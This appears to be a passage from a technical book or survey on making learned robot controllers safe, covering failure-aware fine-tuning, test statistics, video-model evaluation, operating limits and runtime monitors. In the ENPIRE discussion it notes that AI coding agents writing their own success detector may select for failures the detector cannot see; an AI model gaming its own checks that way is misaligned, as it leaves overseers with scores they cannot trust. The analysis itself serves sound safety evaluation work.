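As in Recovery RL, the recovery policy takes over when this risk is above a chosen limit. Suppose γ_risk is 0.9 and the model predicts a 50% chance of failure three steps ahead and none before that. The predicted risk is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36, which would trigger a recovery at a limit of 0.3.

Only the task policy continues to learn during practice. The world model and the recovery policy stay fixed, since there are too few examples of failure to keep training the recovery policy reliably. (The task policy learns from a mixture of its own steps and recoveries, so the bias that *SafeExplorer* corrects may arise here as well.)

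### FailureBench and the Franka arm

To test FARL in simulation, Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four robot-arm tasks in which certain events count as failures that require intervention. They collected 20 task demonstrations, 120 recovery demonstrations and between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions containing failures. A transition is one step of experience, consisting of a state, an action and what followed.

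The table gives the average number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of fine-tuning. The last two columns show what happened when Li and colleagues replaced one part of their method:

| Task | What counts as a failure | FARL | Recovery RL's critic instead of the world model | Planned instead of learned recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck | It leaves the work area | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
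| Kick a ball | It leaves the field | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | It hits the wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | Something hits the vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

FARL had 43.6% fewer failure episodes on average than Uni-O4, the same fine-tuning method without protection. Looking a few steps ahead helped most with the rolling ball, where the simpler critic led to 92% more failures. On the vase task, FARL's failure count varied by about 700 between runs, so the differences on that task may be due to chance.

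Even so, the robot would damage more than 3,000 fragile objects in a million steps, which would take about 56 hours at the five actions per second that the physical arm used. FARL reduces the damage when a robot practises with replaceable objects, but the robot would still damage too many for FARL to be used with anything irreplaceable.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting policies with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, the constrained methods that try to stay within a cost limit. Both ended with far lower rewards than FARL. On the puck task, for example, they reached 156 and 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. Li and colleagues suggest that the constrained methods pull the policy away from what it learned beforehand.

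The hardware experiments used a Franka Emika Panda arm on three tasks. The arm pushed a supposedly fragile object past a wall, pushed another object while a person moved a decorative flower into its path, and kicked a ball on uneven artificial turf. For each task, someone spent 30 to 60 minutes teleoperating the arm to record 40 to 80 trajectories, including successes, recoveries and failures. The arm then practised for 50 episodes per task, and Li and colleagues report 73.1% fewer failures requiring intervention than with Uni-O4.

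This is a large reduction for an hour's preparation, but the hardware comparison counts failing steps rather than failed episodes. An object that stays pressed against the wall for two seconds could add ten failing steps, so some of the reduction may come from shorter failures rather than fewer failures.

Li and colleagues also report an 11.3% rise in performance, which is FARL's average gain over its own starting policies. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 gained about 15%, although it started lower on every task and finished lower on two of the three. The hardware results are therefore stronger evidence that FARL prevents failures than that it speeds up learning.

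### The assumption that recovery works

Li and colleagues state their main assumption openly. For any state s,

**Pr(the recovery policy's action in s is safe) ≥ 1 − ε_rec,**

where ε_rec is a small failure rate. They also assume that safe actions lead to better results than risky ones by at least some margin. From this they prove that replacing risky actions helps the task policy improve, and that it helps most when risky situations are frequent and recoveries are good. The theorem is about learning progress and puts no limit on the number of failures.

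The assumption can hold only in states where recovery is still possible, not in "any state". Once a ball is rolling towards the boundary faster than the arm can follow, no action is safe, however good the recovery policy is. The assumption therefore also depends on the world model predicting the danger early enough.

A small ε_rec can also add up over a recovery. If each recovery action has a 2% chance of being unsafe and a recovery takes ten actions, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 18%, assuming the actions are independent. *SafeExplorer*'s advice to measure how often whole recoveries succeed applies here too. An engineer can measure this by placing the robot in near-failures with an unbreakable object.

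### Will future failures look like the recorded ones?

Like Recovery RL's critic, the world model can only detect failures that resemble its training examples. In simulation, Li and colleagues produced these examples by adding random noise to the pretrained policy's commands, because the commands would soon be similarly noisy during practice. For the physical robot, a person steered the arm into failures that seemed likely to occur. The drop in failures suggests that these predictions were good for 50 episodes on the same table with the same objects.

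A model trained to predict failures may become less accurate in longer use. Fine-tuning changes the policy, which can take the arm to places that neither the noise nor the person reached during data collection. The surroundings also change when somebody moves a wall or brings a heavier object. Failures that nobody thought of, such as the arm hitting its own camera, are missing from the training data from the start. Li and colleagues mention unseen kinds of failure as a subject for future work, but they do not test their method with one kind withheld from training.

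The effect of unfamiliar failures is easy to calculate if someone can measure how well the model detects each kind. Let q be the share of upcoming failures that are unfamiliar, m the share of familiar failures that the model misses, and u the share of unfamiliar ones that it misses. Then

**share missed = (1 − q) × m + q × u.**

For example, if the model misses 5% of familiar failures (m) and 60% of unfamiliar ones (u), it misses about 8% of all failures when one in twenty is unfamiliar, and 27% when two in five are. The unfamiliar share, q, also tends to rise when the method works well, because the robot avoids the familiar failures and unfamiliar ones make up more of those that remain.

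Engineers can roughly estimate u by withholding one kind of failure from the training data. For example, they could train the world model without any recordings of left-side collisions, then stage such collisions with a foam block. If the model misses most of them, it has learned particular accidents rather than what collisions have in common.

### What a fixed data set leaves out

FARL's first phase uses *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings. The robot can be switched off during this learning, so new failures can occur only once the finished policy runs on the robot.

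Whether they do depends largely on *coverage*, which is how well the recordings represent what the new policy will do. One common way to express this compares the share of steps in which the policy π is in state s and takes action a, written d_π(s, a), with the share of such steps in the recordings, d_D(s, a). Coverage is good if, for a fairly small number K,

**d_π(s, a) ≤ K × d_D(s, a) for every s and a.**

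If K is 10, anything that the policy does in 1% of its steps makes up at least 0.1% of the recordings, or 100 steps out of 100,000. If the policy does something that is not in the recordings, no value of K is large enough.

Such a gap is dangerous because the critic may overrate the missing action and draw the policy towards it, much as in As and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. A robot that practises while it learns would correct the error by trying the action and getting less reward than predicted, but a robot that learns offline can't do this. Li and colleagues describe two usual remedies: giving unfamiliar actions low values and keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Both make surprises less likely but limit the robot to what its demonstrators happened to do.

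Recordings of skilled people can lack examples of dangerous situations. If an operator always lifts a cup well clear of the table edge, the program cannot learn from the recordings whether the space near the edge is dangerous or merely inconvenient. Human corrections during training supply some of the missing examples, but only for dangers that occurred while someone was watching.

Failures in the training data should be counted too, because people had to let them happen. FARL's figure of a 73.1% reduction in failures leaves out the ones people staged beforehand. If unprotected training causes 100 failures and protected training causes 27, but the recordings took another 40, the total falls from 100 to 67, a reduction of only 33%.

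A staged failure can do much less harm than a spontaneous one, since the operator can use a plastic cup and keep everyone at a distance. But no one should record real collisions with people to get training data. A dummy can stand in for the person, but it won't step back or grab the robot's arm.

### Practising in randomised simulations

In a simulator, a program can collect as many failures as it needs, but the simulated robot differs from the real one. Domain randomisation, the usual preparation for that difference, has a precise objective. Let ξ stand for the properties of one simulated world, such as floor friction, the robot's mass, the delay of its motors and the lighting. The engineer chooses a distribution p(ξ), and the program looks for the policy that maximises

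**E over ξ from p(ξ) [ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | ξ] ].**

The inner average is over the randomness within one simulated world, and the outer average is over the worlds. The method relies on the real world being one of these, or close enough to one that the same policy works. If the simulated friction coefficient ranges from 0.4 to 1.0 and a wet tile has a coefficient of 0.3, good results in simulation don't show that the policy will work on the tile.

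A policy can also be dangerous in real conditions that fall within the simulated range, because training maximizes average reward. A policy that falls on the most slippery 5% of simulated floors may lose only about 5% of its reward, so training may still produce it if it walks faster on the others. If friction, load and motor delay vary independently, all three will be in their worst tenth in only about one of every 1,000 simulated worlds. A real robot that carries heavy boxes across a wet floor on a low battery might face that combination every week.

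Widening the range covers more real conditions but makes the policy more cautious, for the same reason that robust control is cautious. It also cannot add effects that the simulator doesn't model. If simulated floors are always rigid, no friction setting will make them behave like loose carpet.

An engineer can check part of the assumption with simple instruments. They can measure friction by pulling a weighted robot foot across each floor with a spring scale, and use a high-speed camera to measure the delay between command and movement. If a measured value is near the edge of the simulated range, the engineer should widen the range and train again. No comparable measurement exists for effects missing from the simulator, so the engineer has to find those in trials on the real robot.

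### FetchMan: from simulated houses to a real humanoid

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, using no real-world data. The G1 sees through one camera on its head and one on its wrist. The learned policy sends ten commands a second for walking speed, body height, waist, arm and gripper, and a separate, previously trained controller keeps the robot balanced.

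The data came from about 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes. A scripted controller that had access to the exact position of every object carried out the task once in each scene, producing about 650 hours of demonstrations. The program varied the textures, lighting, camera properties, table height and bowl position, and added small errors to the commands.

In new simulated scenes, a policy trained to copy these demonstrations had a success rate of 40% with 5,000 demonstrations, 67% with 50,000, and still 67% with 150,000. Rayyan and colleagues attribute the plateau to missing information that more demonstrations of the same kind could not supply. The scripted controller kept track of which phase of the task it was in, such as walking or reaching, but the policy had to infer the phase from the images. It often reached for the bowl from too far away.

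Reinforcement learning in simulation did better. The program started eight attempts from exactly the same situation, scored each one 1 for a successful fetch and 0 otherwise, and made the actions in the better attempts more likely. Such exact repetition is practically impossible with a physical robot. The results were:

| Policy | Simulation, 100 trials | Physical G1, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 67% | 56.7% |
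| With reinforcement learning | 83% | 73.3% |

The physical robot succeeded in 22 of 30 trials (73%) in rooms it had never seen. With so few trials, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the drop from 83%. The gain from reinforcement learning on hardware is also uncertain by itself, but it matches the gain in simulation.

Training on a wide range of simulated scenes does not ensure transfer to a physical robot, as two variants of the policy show. One used a different pretrained network to process images, and the other commanded absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current ones. They succeeded in 42% and 45% of simulated trials, while the comparable figure for the original was 67%. On the physical robot, neither fetched the bowl in any of ten trials. The variants differed from the original in design, not in the range of scenes, so the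 result on hardware depended on how the policy processed images and gave commands as well as on what it had practised.

The 73.3% is the rate of completed tasks. Rayyan and colleagues do not report falls or collisions, so the eight failures could include anything from a missed grasp to a fall. The reward also depended only on the bowl. A simulated robot that knocked over a lamp and then picked up the bowl earned the full point, so training gave it no incentive to avoid the lamp.

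The simulation varies the floor's appearance but not its friction or anything about the robot's weight. Rayyan and colleagues assume that the balance controller behaves the same in simulation and on hardware because both run the same software. That is reasonable on a firm, dry floor, but the same software produces different movements when a foot slips. They acknowledge that the learned policy cannot brace the robot against a heavy object or help it recover from a push that is too strong for the balance controller. Even if the robot picked up every bowl, someone who wants it to carry pots across a wet kitchen floor would therefore need new evidence about its balance.

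## What tests show about a learned controller

Before anyone relies on a learned controller, someone usually runs it many times and counts the failures. Using that count to predict failures in service requires five premises:

1. The trials are independent, so one outcome doesn't make the next more or less likely.
2. The test conditions match the conditions of use.
3. The policy is frozen, so the controller in service is the one that took the test.
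4. The testers notice every failure.
5. The test results played no part in choosing the policy.

### The limit after n clean trials

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention rules out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The values that remain satisfy (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05, which gives

**p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).**

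For large n this is close to 3/n. Some values:

| Clean trials | Highest p at 95% confidence | Failures a day at that p, with 200 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.6 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

The true rate may be far below the limit. The 95% means that if many teams calculated limits this way, at most one in twenty would get a limit below the true rate.

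Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes per trial and eight hours a day, that is 125 working days. If the robot fails once, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

### A thousand successes in a row

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the longest records without a failure for learned robot arms. Its system first imitates human demonstrations, then improves by reinforcement learning on recorded attempts, and finally practices briefly on the physical robot. The eight tasks included pouring, folding towels, unscrewing a nut and folding cardboard boxes. The system succeeded in all 1,000 trials in the final hardware tests. Infobae's *Así es el robot que aprende como un niño para dominar habilidades* (2026) reported this as a single robot succeeding in 1,000 tests.

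The 1,000 trials cover 15 combinations of controller and task, on several different arms. Each task had a controller that computes an action in ten steps, and most also had a faster version that needs only one. Thirteen of the combinations had 50 trials each, one had 100, and towel folding with the fast controller had 250. The 0.3% limit on the failure rate applies only to someone who uses all 15 combinations in the same proportions as the trials. A factory that wants boxes folded by one of these controllers has 50 relevant trials, which give a limit of 5.8%. If that controller failed 5.8% of the time and the other 14 combinations never failed, there would still be a 5% chance that all 1,000 trials succeeded.

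Lei and colleagues left out a sixteenth combination for safety reasons. When the arm removed a squeezed orange from the juicer, its planned position could jump between pushing and grasping, and the fast controller made this worse. Leaving this combination out was sensible, but the 100% result doesn't cover it.

The juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. If failures occur at a constant average rate, this result is compatible with a rate as high as one failure every 2.3 hours. The run is better evidence that the robot can work in a place where it did not train than that it rarely fails.

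### When trials mislead

Trials run in the same room, on the same robot and on the same afternoon are seldom fully independent. Suppose a team runs 50 trials in five sessions, and the camera calibration at the start of each session largely determines whether the robot succeeds. The team then has closer to five independent trials, for which the limit is 45%. Spreading the trials over more days, robots and operators helps, as does reporting each session's results separately.

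Choosing a policy by its test results is another common way to get a misleading clean record. If a team tests 20 saved versions of a policy 50 times each, and every version has a 5% chance of failing each test, there is about an 80% chance that at least one version will have no failures. Reporting only that version's results would make it look better than the others, although it isn't. The remedy is to test the chosen version again in new trials.

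The same problem can arise when software makes the choices. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, in which AI coding agents write a program that detects success and then change the robot's training code so that it succeeds more often. If the same program also produces the final score, the score leaves out any failure the program can't detect, and the agents may have selected for such failures.

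The bound also applies only to the exact controller tested. RL-100's fast controllers learned to copy the slower ones, but they still needed their own trials. A policy tested with its backup on needs separate trials with the backup off. A policy that keeps learning after release soon differs from the version that was tested.

Missed failures raise the upper limit on p. In most of RL-100's training, a person pressed a key when the robot completed the task. Someone watching for a folded towel may not notice that the gripper scraped the table. If observers notice only 80% of failures, the limit after 50 trials with no observed failures is 7.3%.

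### Success is not the same as safety

Even a correct limit covers only the failures that the testers counted, and most robot tests count unfinished tasks. Suppose two policies each carry a cup across a table 100 times:

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the cup and hits nothing | 95 | 91 |
| Delivers the cup but hits something on the way | 0 | 4 |
| Stops before finishing and hits nothing | 5 | 1 |
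| Hits something and does not finish | 0 | 4 |

Both policies succeeded in 95% of trials. Policy A had no collisions, while Policy B had collisions in eight trials, four of which counted as successes.

A results table has to report collisions separately from unfinished tasks, and include collisions that happened in successful trials. It should also list what the robot hit, how hard, and how often a person or a safety filter stepped in. Without the number of interventions, readers can't distinguish a policy that an alert tester stopped five times from one that stopped by itself.

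RL-100's results show that a success rate can leave out how a robot failed. In one task, an arm pushes a T-shaped block into a slot only 3 millimetres wider on each side. Lei and colleagues note that pushing the block in at the wrong angle can break the tool at the end of the arm. A controller trained only by imitation failed in 18 of 50 trials, but the published success rates don't separate broken tools from attempts that ran out of time. During training, attempts that an operator stopped for safety got the same zero for task completion as those that timed out.

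A higher success rate may sometimes mean less safety. To test robustness, Lei and colleagues had a person's hand turn against the robot for up to four seconds during the unscrewing task. The robot completed the task every time, which is good if the resistance comes from a stiff thread. But if it comes from somebody whose fingers are caught, the robot should stop, and stopping would count as a failure in this test.

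A success rate that allows retries hides more failures. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports that ENPIRE's 99% success rate allows up to eight attempts per subtask. If the attempts were independent, a 44% chance of success on each one would be enough to reach 99%, with about 1.3 failed attempts per subtask. ENPIRE's robots learn from each failed attempt, so their actual figures will differ. Retries do little harm when a pin misses its box, but they can't repair a circuit board that the robot has already cracked.

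### What the test room leaves out

Most hardware tests take place in the room where the robot trained, with the same objects on a cleared table and a person who resets the scene after each trial. Each of these conditions rules out some failures. Using the same room keeps the lighting and camera position the same. A cleared table has little on it to knock over, so a lack of collisions may be due more to the table than to the policy. Because the objects don't change, the robot never handles a heavier or more slippery cup. Because a person resets the scene, the robot never has to work around a towel it dropped in an earlier trial.

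RL-100's tests were more varied than many. The T-shaped block could start anywhere in an area of 55 by 60 centimetres, at any angle. But the slot was always in the same place, and in every task the objects started inside a marked area. The controllers received the scene as 512 or 1,024 points in space, after the program had cropped out everything outside a chosen region. A person's hand would be invisible to the controller until it entered that region, close to the work.

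Lei and colleagues also measured what happened when they changed the conditions. Without further training, the success rates on hardware were:

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pouring water instead of nuts | 90% |
| Pushing the T-block on a different surface | 100% |
| Pushing the T-block among other objects | 80% |
| Bowling on a different surface | 100% |
| Folding a towel of an unfamiliar shape | 80% |
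| Folding a box of an unfamiliar shape, turned to an unusual angle | 90% |

The average success rate is 90%, compared with 100% under the original conditions. This is a good result for changes the robot has never practised. But in four of the six tests it failed in at least 10% of trials, well above the 5.8% upper limit on the failure rate calculated from 50 trials without a failure. That limit was valid only for the original conditions. In a test with a larger change, pouring into a new container, the robot succeeded in 60% of trials even after extra training.

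These percentages are rough, because they are round numbers that probably come from only about ten trials each. Most of the tests also changed one thing at a time, while moving a robot to a new building changes the lighting, furniture and objects together.

### Testing in many laboratories

One way to get more varied conditions is to have other people run the tests. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), seven academic institutions tested seven policies on the same kind of robot, a single arm on a movable table. All the policies could follow written instructions, so testers were free to invent their own tasks. Each comparison worked as follows:

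1. A central server picked two policies at random and did not tell the tester which they were.
2. The tester arranged a scene and wrote an instruction.
3. The robot ran both policies one after the other, from starting conditions as similar as the tester could make them.
4. The tester scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why.

Many such choices can be combined into a ranking. In a standard method, each policy gets an ability score θ, and

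**Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).**

A policy whose score is 1 higher than another's should win 73% of comparisons between them. Atreya and colleagues added estimates of task difficulty, because a task that is trivial or impossible for both policies reveals little about which is better.

To check the result, testers also ran the other five policies on every task. This expanded the 612 comparisons to 4,284 trials and produced a full ranking. The pairwise ranking matched the full ranking better than a conventional test did, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. However, the pairwise method had an advantage because its comparisons used the same tasks as the full ranking.

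This is good evidence that varied scenes improve rankings of general-purpose policies, but much weaker evidence about safety. Before a policy joined the pool, a specially trained tester ran it in a few scenes, ready to intervene, and only policies that passed went to the other laboratories. This screening protects the robots, but it also keeps the policies most likely to damage something out of the ranking. Although a faster arm hits harder, testers often preferred the policy that moved more quickly or confidently when both made equal progress.

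A ranking also doesn't give a failure rate, so the best of seven policies may still be too dangerous to use. Results from seven sites are weak evidence that a policy will work at an eighth. If a policy caused no trouble at seven randomly chosen sites, up to 35% of all sites could still be unsuitable for it. Atreya and colleagues add that freely chosen scenes make it hard to study the effect of a single change, such as a different camera angle, so they recommend smaller controlled tests as well.

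### Comparing two policies

Engineers replacing a controller often need to know whether the new one is better. In RL-100, the pouring robot succeeded in 46 of 50 trials after the middle stage of training and in all 50 after the final stage. If the two controllers were equally good and four of the 100 trials failed, all four failures would come from the earlier controller about 6% of the time. Across all eight tasks, the earlier controllers failed in 33 of 400 trials and the slower version of the final controllers failed in none of 450, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. The final stage therefore clearly helped overall, but the evidence for any one task is weaker.

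Small differences between policies take many trials to confirm. An ordinary statistical test needs roughly 300 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 45% to 55%. If engineers check the results ten times during a test and stop once the new policy appears to be winning, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate rises to about 19%, because each check is another chance to mistake random fluctuation for improvement.

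*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test for comparing two policies. The engineer sets the acceptable chance of a false claim beforehand and may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The larger the difference between the policies, the fewer trials the test needs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to finer measures than success or failure, which can show a difference sooner. An engineer could use it to compare contact forces, for example.

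These methods require fewer trials and discourage wishful reading of results, but rare accidents are still hard to measure. Detecting an improvement from one accident in 1,000 trials to one in 2,000 would take about 37,000 trials of each policy with an ordinary statistical test, and still thousands with a more efficient method.

### Testing in simulators and video models

Running that many trials is practical in simulation, but a policy can do much better there than on the robot, as FetchMan's two variants did. In ENPIRE, all three coding agents solved the T-block task in simulation, but The Decoder reports that two of them failed on the physical robot.

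Conventional simulators also require someone to model every object, which is especially hard for cloth and liquids. A newer alternative is a video model, a world model that generates camera images. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team further trained a general video generator on robot recordings. The policy receives a starting image and chooses its movements, the model generates video of the predicted result, and the policy reacts to the new images. After eight seconds, a person judges whether the robot in the video completed the task.

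The team compared these judgements with more than 1,600 trials on a physical two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. One measure of agreement was the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. Another, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures mistakes in the ranking:

**MMRV = the average, over all policies, of the largest real difference in success rate from any policy that the model ranked on the wrong side.**

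Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time on the real robot, and the model ranks the first two in the wrong order. The largest violation for each of those two is 0.1, the difference between their real success rates, and the third policy's is 0. The MMRV is the mean of these three values, about 0.07. A perfect ranking scores 0.

Several groups have since reported close agreement. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, pair a faster video model with an automatic judge of task progress. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests six policies in 90 sessions each, with GPT-5 judging the videos. Its model receives the starting image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy doesn't have to react to generated images. *DreamTrue* (2026) concentrates on reproducing failed grasps. The results are:

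| Work | Predictions compared with | Agreement | What was scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team, one policy under changed conditions | Hardware | Pearson 0.86, MMRV 0.06 | Task success |
| Jeon and Ye | Hardware | Pearson 0.989, rank correlation 0.970 | Task progress |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Hardware | Pearson 0.983, MMRV 0.002 | Task success |
| *DreamTrue* | A physics simulator | Rank correlation 0.937, average error 7.1 percentage points | Task success |

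The figures support using video models to choose which policies to test on hardware. The Gemini team's model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance most, a changed background less, and extra toys on the table least. The correlation of 0.86 is rough because it rests on only four kinds of change. The videos also helped explain failures. When told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, the policy often reached for a familiar banana.

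Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If a model predicts exactly half of every real success rate, the correlation is still 1. The Gemini team's predicted rates were lower than the real ones. The older models tested in *DreamTrue* predicted rates that were too high because they tended to show failed grasps as successful. According to the line fitted to their predictions, a policy with a real success rate of 10% would have a predicted rate of about 18%. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, considers such predictions valuable for ranking policies even though the rates don't always match the real ones.

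The models' most serious weakness for safety is in simulating physical contact. In one of the Gemini team's videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model followed the arm's movements well but had trouble simulating object interaction realistically. Most of the accidents that matter involve contact, so a model may be least reliable in the situations that are most important to test for safety.

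Agreement on familiar policies may not carry over to new ones either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, warns that a video model may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. A policy selected for its score in the video model is especially likely to exploit such an error, because selecting for high scores favors overestimates, as it does when picking the best of 20 tested versions.

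More simulated trials do not remove this kind of error. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the model's error. With a possible error of 7 percentage points, a million simulated trials without a failure still give an upper limit of about 7% on the real failure rate, which is higher than the limit from 50 failure-free trials on the robot.

None of the agreement figures in the table measure collisions or injuries. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a model used for testing should preserve the policies' "risk profile" as well as their ranking and success rates, but its key measure is again the correlation between success rates. A model could therefore score almost perfectly while showing every collision as a harmless stop.

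### Looking for failures on purpose

The Gemini team searched for examples of unsafe behaviour instead of estimating how often it occurred. They used AI models to create scenes with a hazard, such as a knife, a full glass or a person's hand, and an ambiguous request for each scene. They kept only scenes in which both the image and the request were needed to tell what was safe. They left out plainly dangerous requests because a simple check could refuse those without running the policy.

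In one generated video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a human hand on the way. In another, it closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it. The team then staged both scenes with a physical robot and props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This confirms that a video model can reveal real dangers before anyone is exposed to them. The published examples don't show how often the model gives false warnings or how many dangers it misses.

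A deliberate search for failures can find in one trial a failure that random testing would take months to reach. Suppose a hand lies next to the block in one of every 10,000 tasks, and the robot touches the hand every time. Random testing would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of including at least one such scene. A tester who thinks of the scene can stage it with a dummy hand the same afternoon.

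The share of failures in a search isn't the failure rate in service, because the tester chose the scenes for being dangerous. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since it may only mean that nobody thought of the right scene. To get from staged scenes to a rate, an engineer has to know how common each kind of scene is:

**Pr(failure) = sum over all kinds of scene of Pr(scene) × Pr(failure in that scene).**

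If a robot passes 300 staged trials with a dummy hand beside the block, its failure rate in that scene is at most about 1%. If hands are that close in one task out of 100, such scenes add at most one failure per 10,000 tasks (0.01%) to the overall rate. Random testing would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the same figure.

The saving depends on how well the dummy stands in for a real, moving hand, and on the one-in-100 estimate. If hands are near the block in one task out of five, the results of the same 300 trials are consistent with 20 times as many failures. The estimate therefore has to come from watching people where the robot will work. The remaining kinds of scene still need their own tests.

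## Operating limits, monitoring and rules in service

A good test result applies only to the conditions of the test, so someone has to keep the robot within those conditions in service. The *operating conditions* are the places, loads, speeds and people for which a deployer declares a controller fit for use. They have to include every assumption behind the safety claim, in a form that staff or software can check during normal work.

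### Turning an assumption into an operating condition

Nobody can check "the floor is not slippery" as it stands. Turning it into an operating condition takes four steps:

1. State it as a quantity that someone can measure, such as the coefficient of friction.
2. Bound it with a number that the tests or the proof support, plus a margin.
3. Monitor it, by deciding who or what measures it and how often.
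4. Define what the robot does when the value leaves its bound or the measurement is missing.

Suppose a wheeled base with an arm carries boxes through a hospital storeroom at 1 metre per second. It weighs 90 kilograms, and its brakes can apply 150 newtons. To come to rest before a person walking towards it reaches it, the robot has to react when that person is still at least this far away:

**d = v × t + v²/(2a) + w × (t + v/a) + e.**

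Here v is the robot's speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the braking rate, w the person's walking speed and e the measurement error. Industrial robots use a similar rule, *speed and separation monitoring*. According to *Physical AI*, the protective distance in this rule allows for motion, reaction and stopping times, and uncertainty.

With a 10-kilogram box on board, the robot brakes at 150/100 = 1.5 m/s². Let t be 0.3 seconds, of which up to 0.1 is the age of the laser scan, w 1.6 metres per second and e 0.1 metres. The distance is then 0.63 + 1.55 + 0.10, or about 2.3 metres. The operating conditions could look like this:

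| Assumption | Bound | Monitor | Response | Distance needed if the bound fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor friction | Coefficient of at least 0.2 | Spring-scale test after cleaning; test brake before each aisle | Stay out until someone dries the floor | 3.0 m at a coefficient of 0.1 |
| Payload | At most 10 kg | Joint torques as the arm lifts the box | Put the box back | 2.5 m with 25 kg |
| Sensor delay | Newest scan at most 0.1 s old | Timestamp check at every control step | Brake at once | 2.8 m with a scan 0.3 s old |
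| People nearby | Nobody within 2.3 m at full speed | Laser scanner | Brake; creep at 0.3 m/s only if nobody is within 1.0 m | Does not apply |

If the first three bounds all fail unnoticed, the robot needs 3.5 metres but still waits until the person is 2.3 metres away. Failures can also share a cause. For example, a burst bottle of soap makes the floor slippery and brings people into the aisle to clean it up.

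Friction is the hardest of the four to monitor, because steady rolling gives almost no information about how well the wheels would grip under braking. The robot does a test brake before the aisle because detecting the soap only when it brakes for a person would be too late. The response to a failed condition also must not depend on that condition, so the robot should not respond to a slippery floor by braking harder.

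### What runtime monitors can detect

The age of sensor data is the easiest thing to check. Each camera image or laser scan has a timestamp, and a program rejects any that are too old. This requires the sensor clocks to be synchronized with the program's clock. If the scanner's clock is 0.2 seconds ahead, a scan that is 0.3 seconds old appears to be only 0.1 seconds old and passes the check.

*Physical AI* applies the same idea to commands. Many policies send several actions at once, and the survey gives each batch an expiry time, after which it needs a new check before the robot can use it. Other health monitors detect overheating processors, drifting calibration and failed handovers between controllers. But these checks would not catch a robot picking up the wrong cup if its data were fresh and its sensors healthy.

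A monitor for model error compares what the robot did with what its model predicted. If the mobile arm should slow down at 1.5 m/s² and manages only 1.0, the difference of 0.5 m/s² suggests a wet floor, a heavy load or worn brakes. The survey warns that small errors do not prove the model right. An hour of steady driving produces small errors but hardly tests the braking model.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a different method, because there is no prediction to compare them with. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. They then agree on familiar scenes and tend to disagree on new ones.

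A new scene, such as a table with a different cloth, may be harmless, so FIPER also samples many possible next movements from the policy and measures how scattered they are. Movements that cluster to the left and right of an obstacle are fine, since either way round may work. A wide scatter suggests that the policy is uncertain. FIPER raises an alarm only when the scores for novelty and scatter have both been high over a recent period.

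### How well prediction works

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, three in simulation and two on physical robots, with policies that had learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They set the alarm thresholds from 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per physical one. The averages show how much depends on the settings:

| Alarm rule | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged by mistake | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time limit |
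|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, cautious threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

When a robot seldom fails, false alarms in 35% of successful runs far outnumber correct alarms. If 5% of runs would fail and the robot makes 200 runs a day, the first rule produces about 76 alarms a day, and only nine are correct. Staff who answer 67 false alarms a day may well start to ignore all alarms. The cautious threshold reduces the total to about 38 a day, but it misses more than a quarter of the failures.

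Results on the two physical tasks were better than the average. Averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone gives 85% for folding a rope and 96% for pushing a chair. However, the researchers chose the threshold type and time-window length that scored best on these same five tasks, so results on a new task may be worse. The last column shows how early in the run the alarm came, not how long before the failure, and an object may already have slipped by then.

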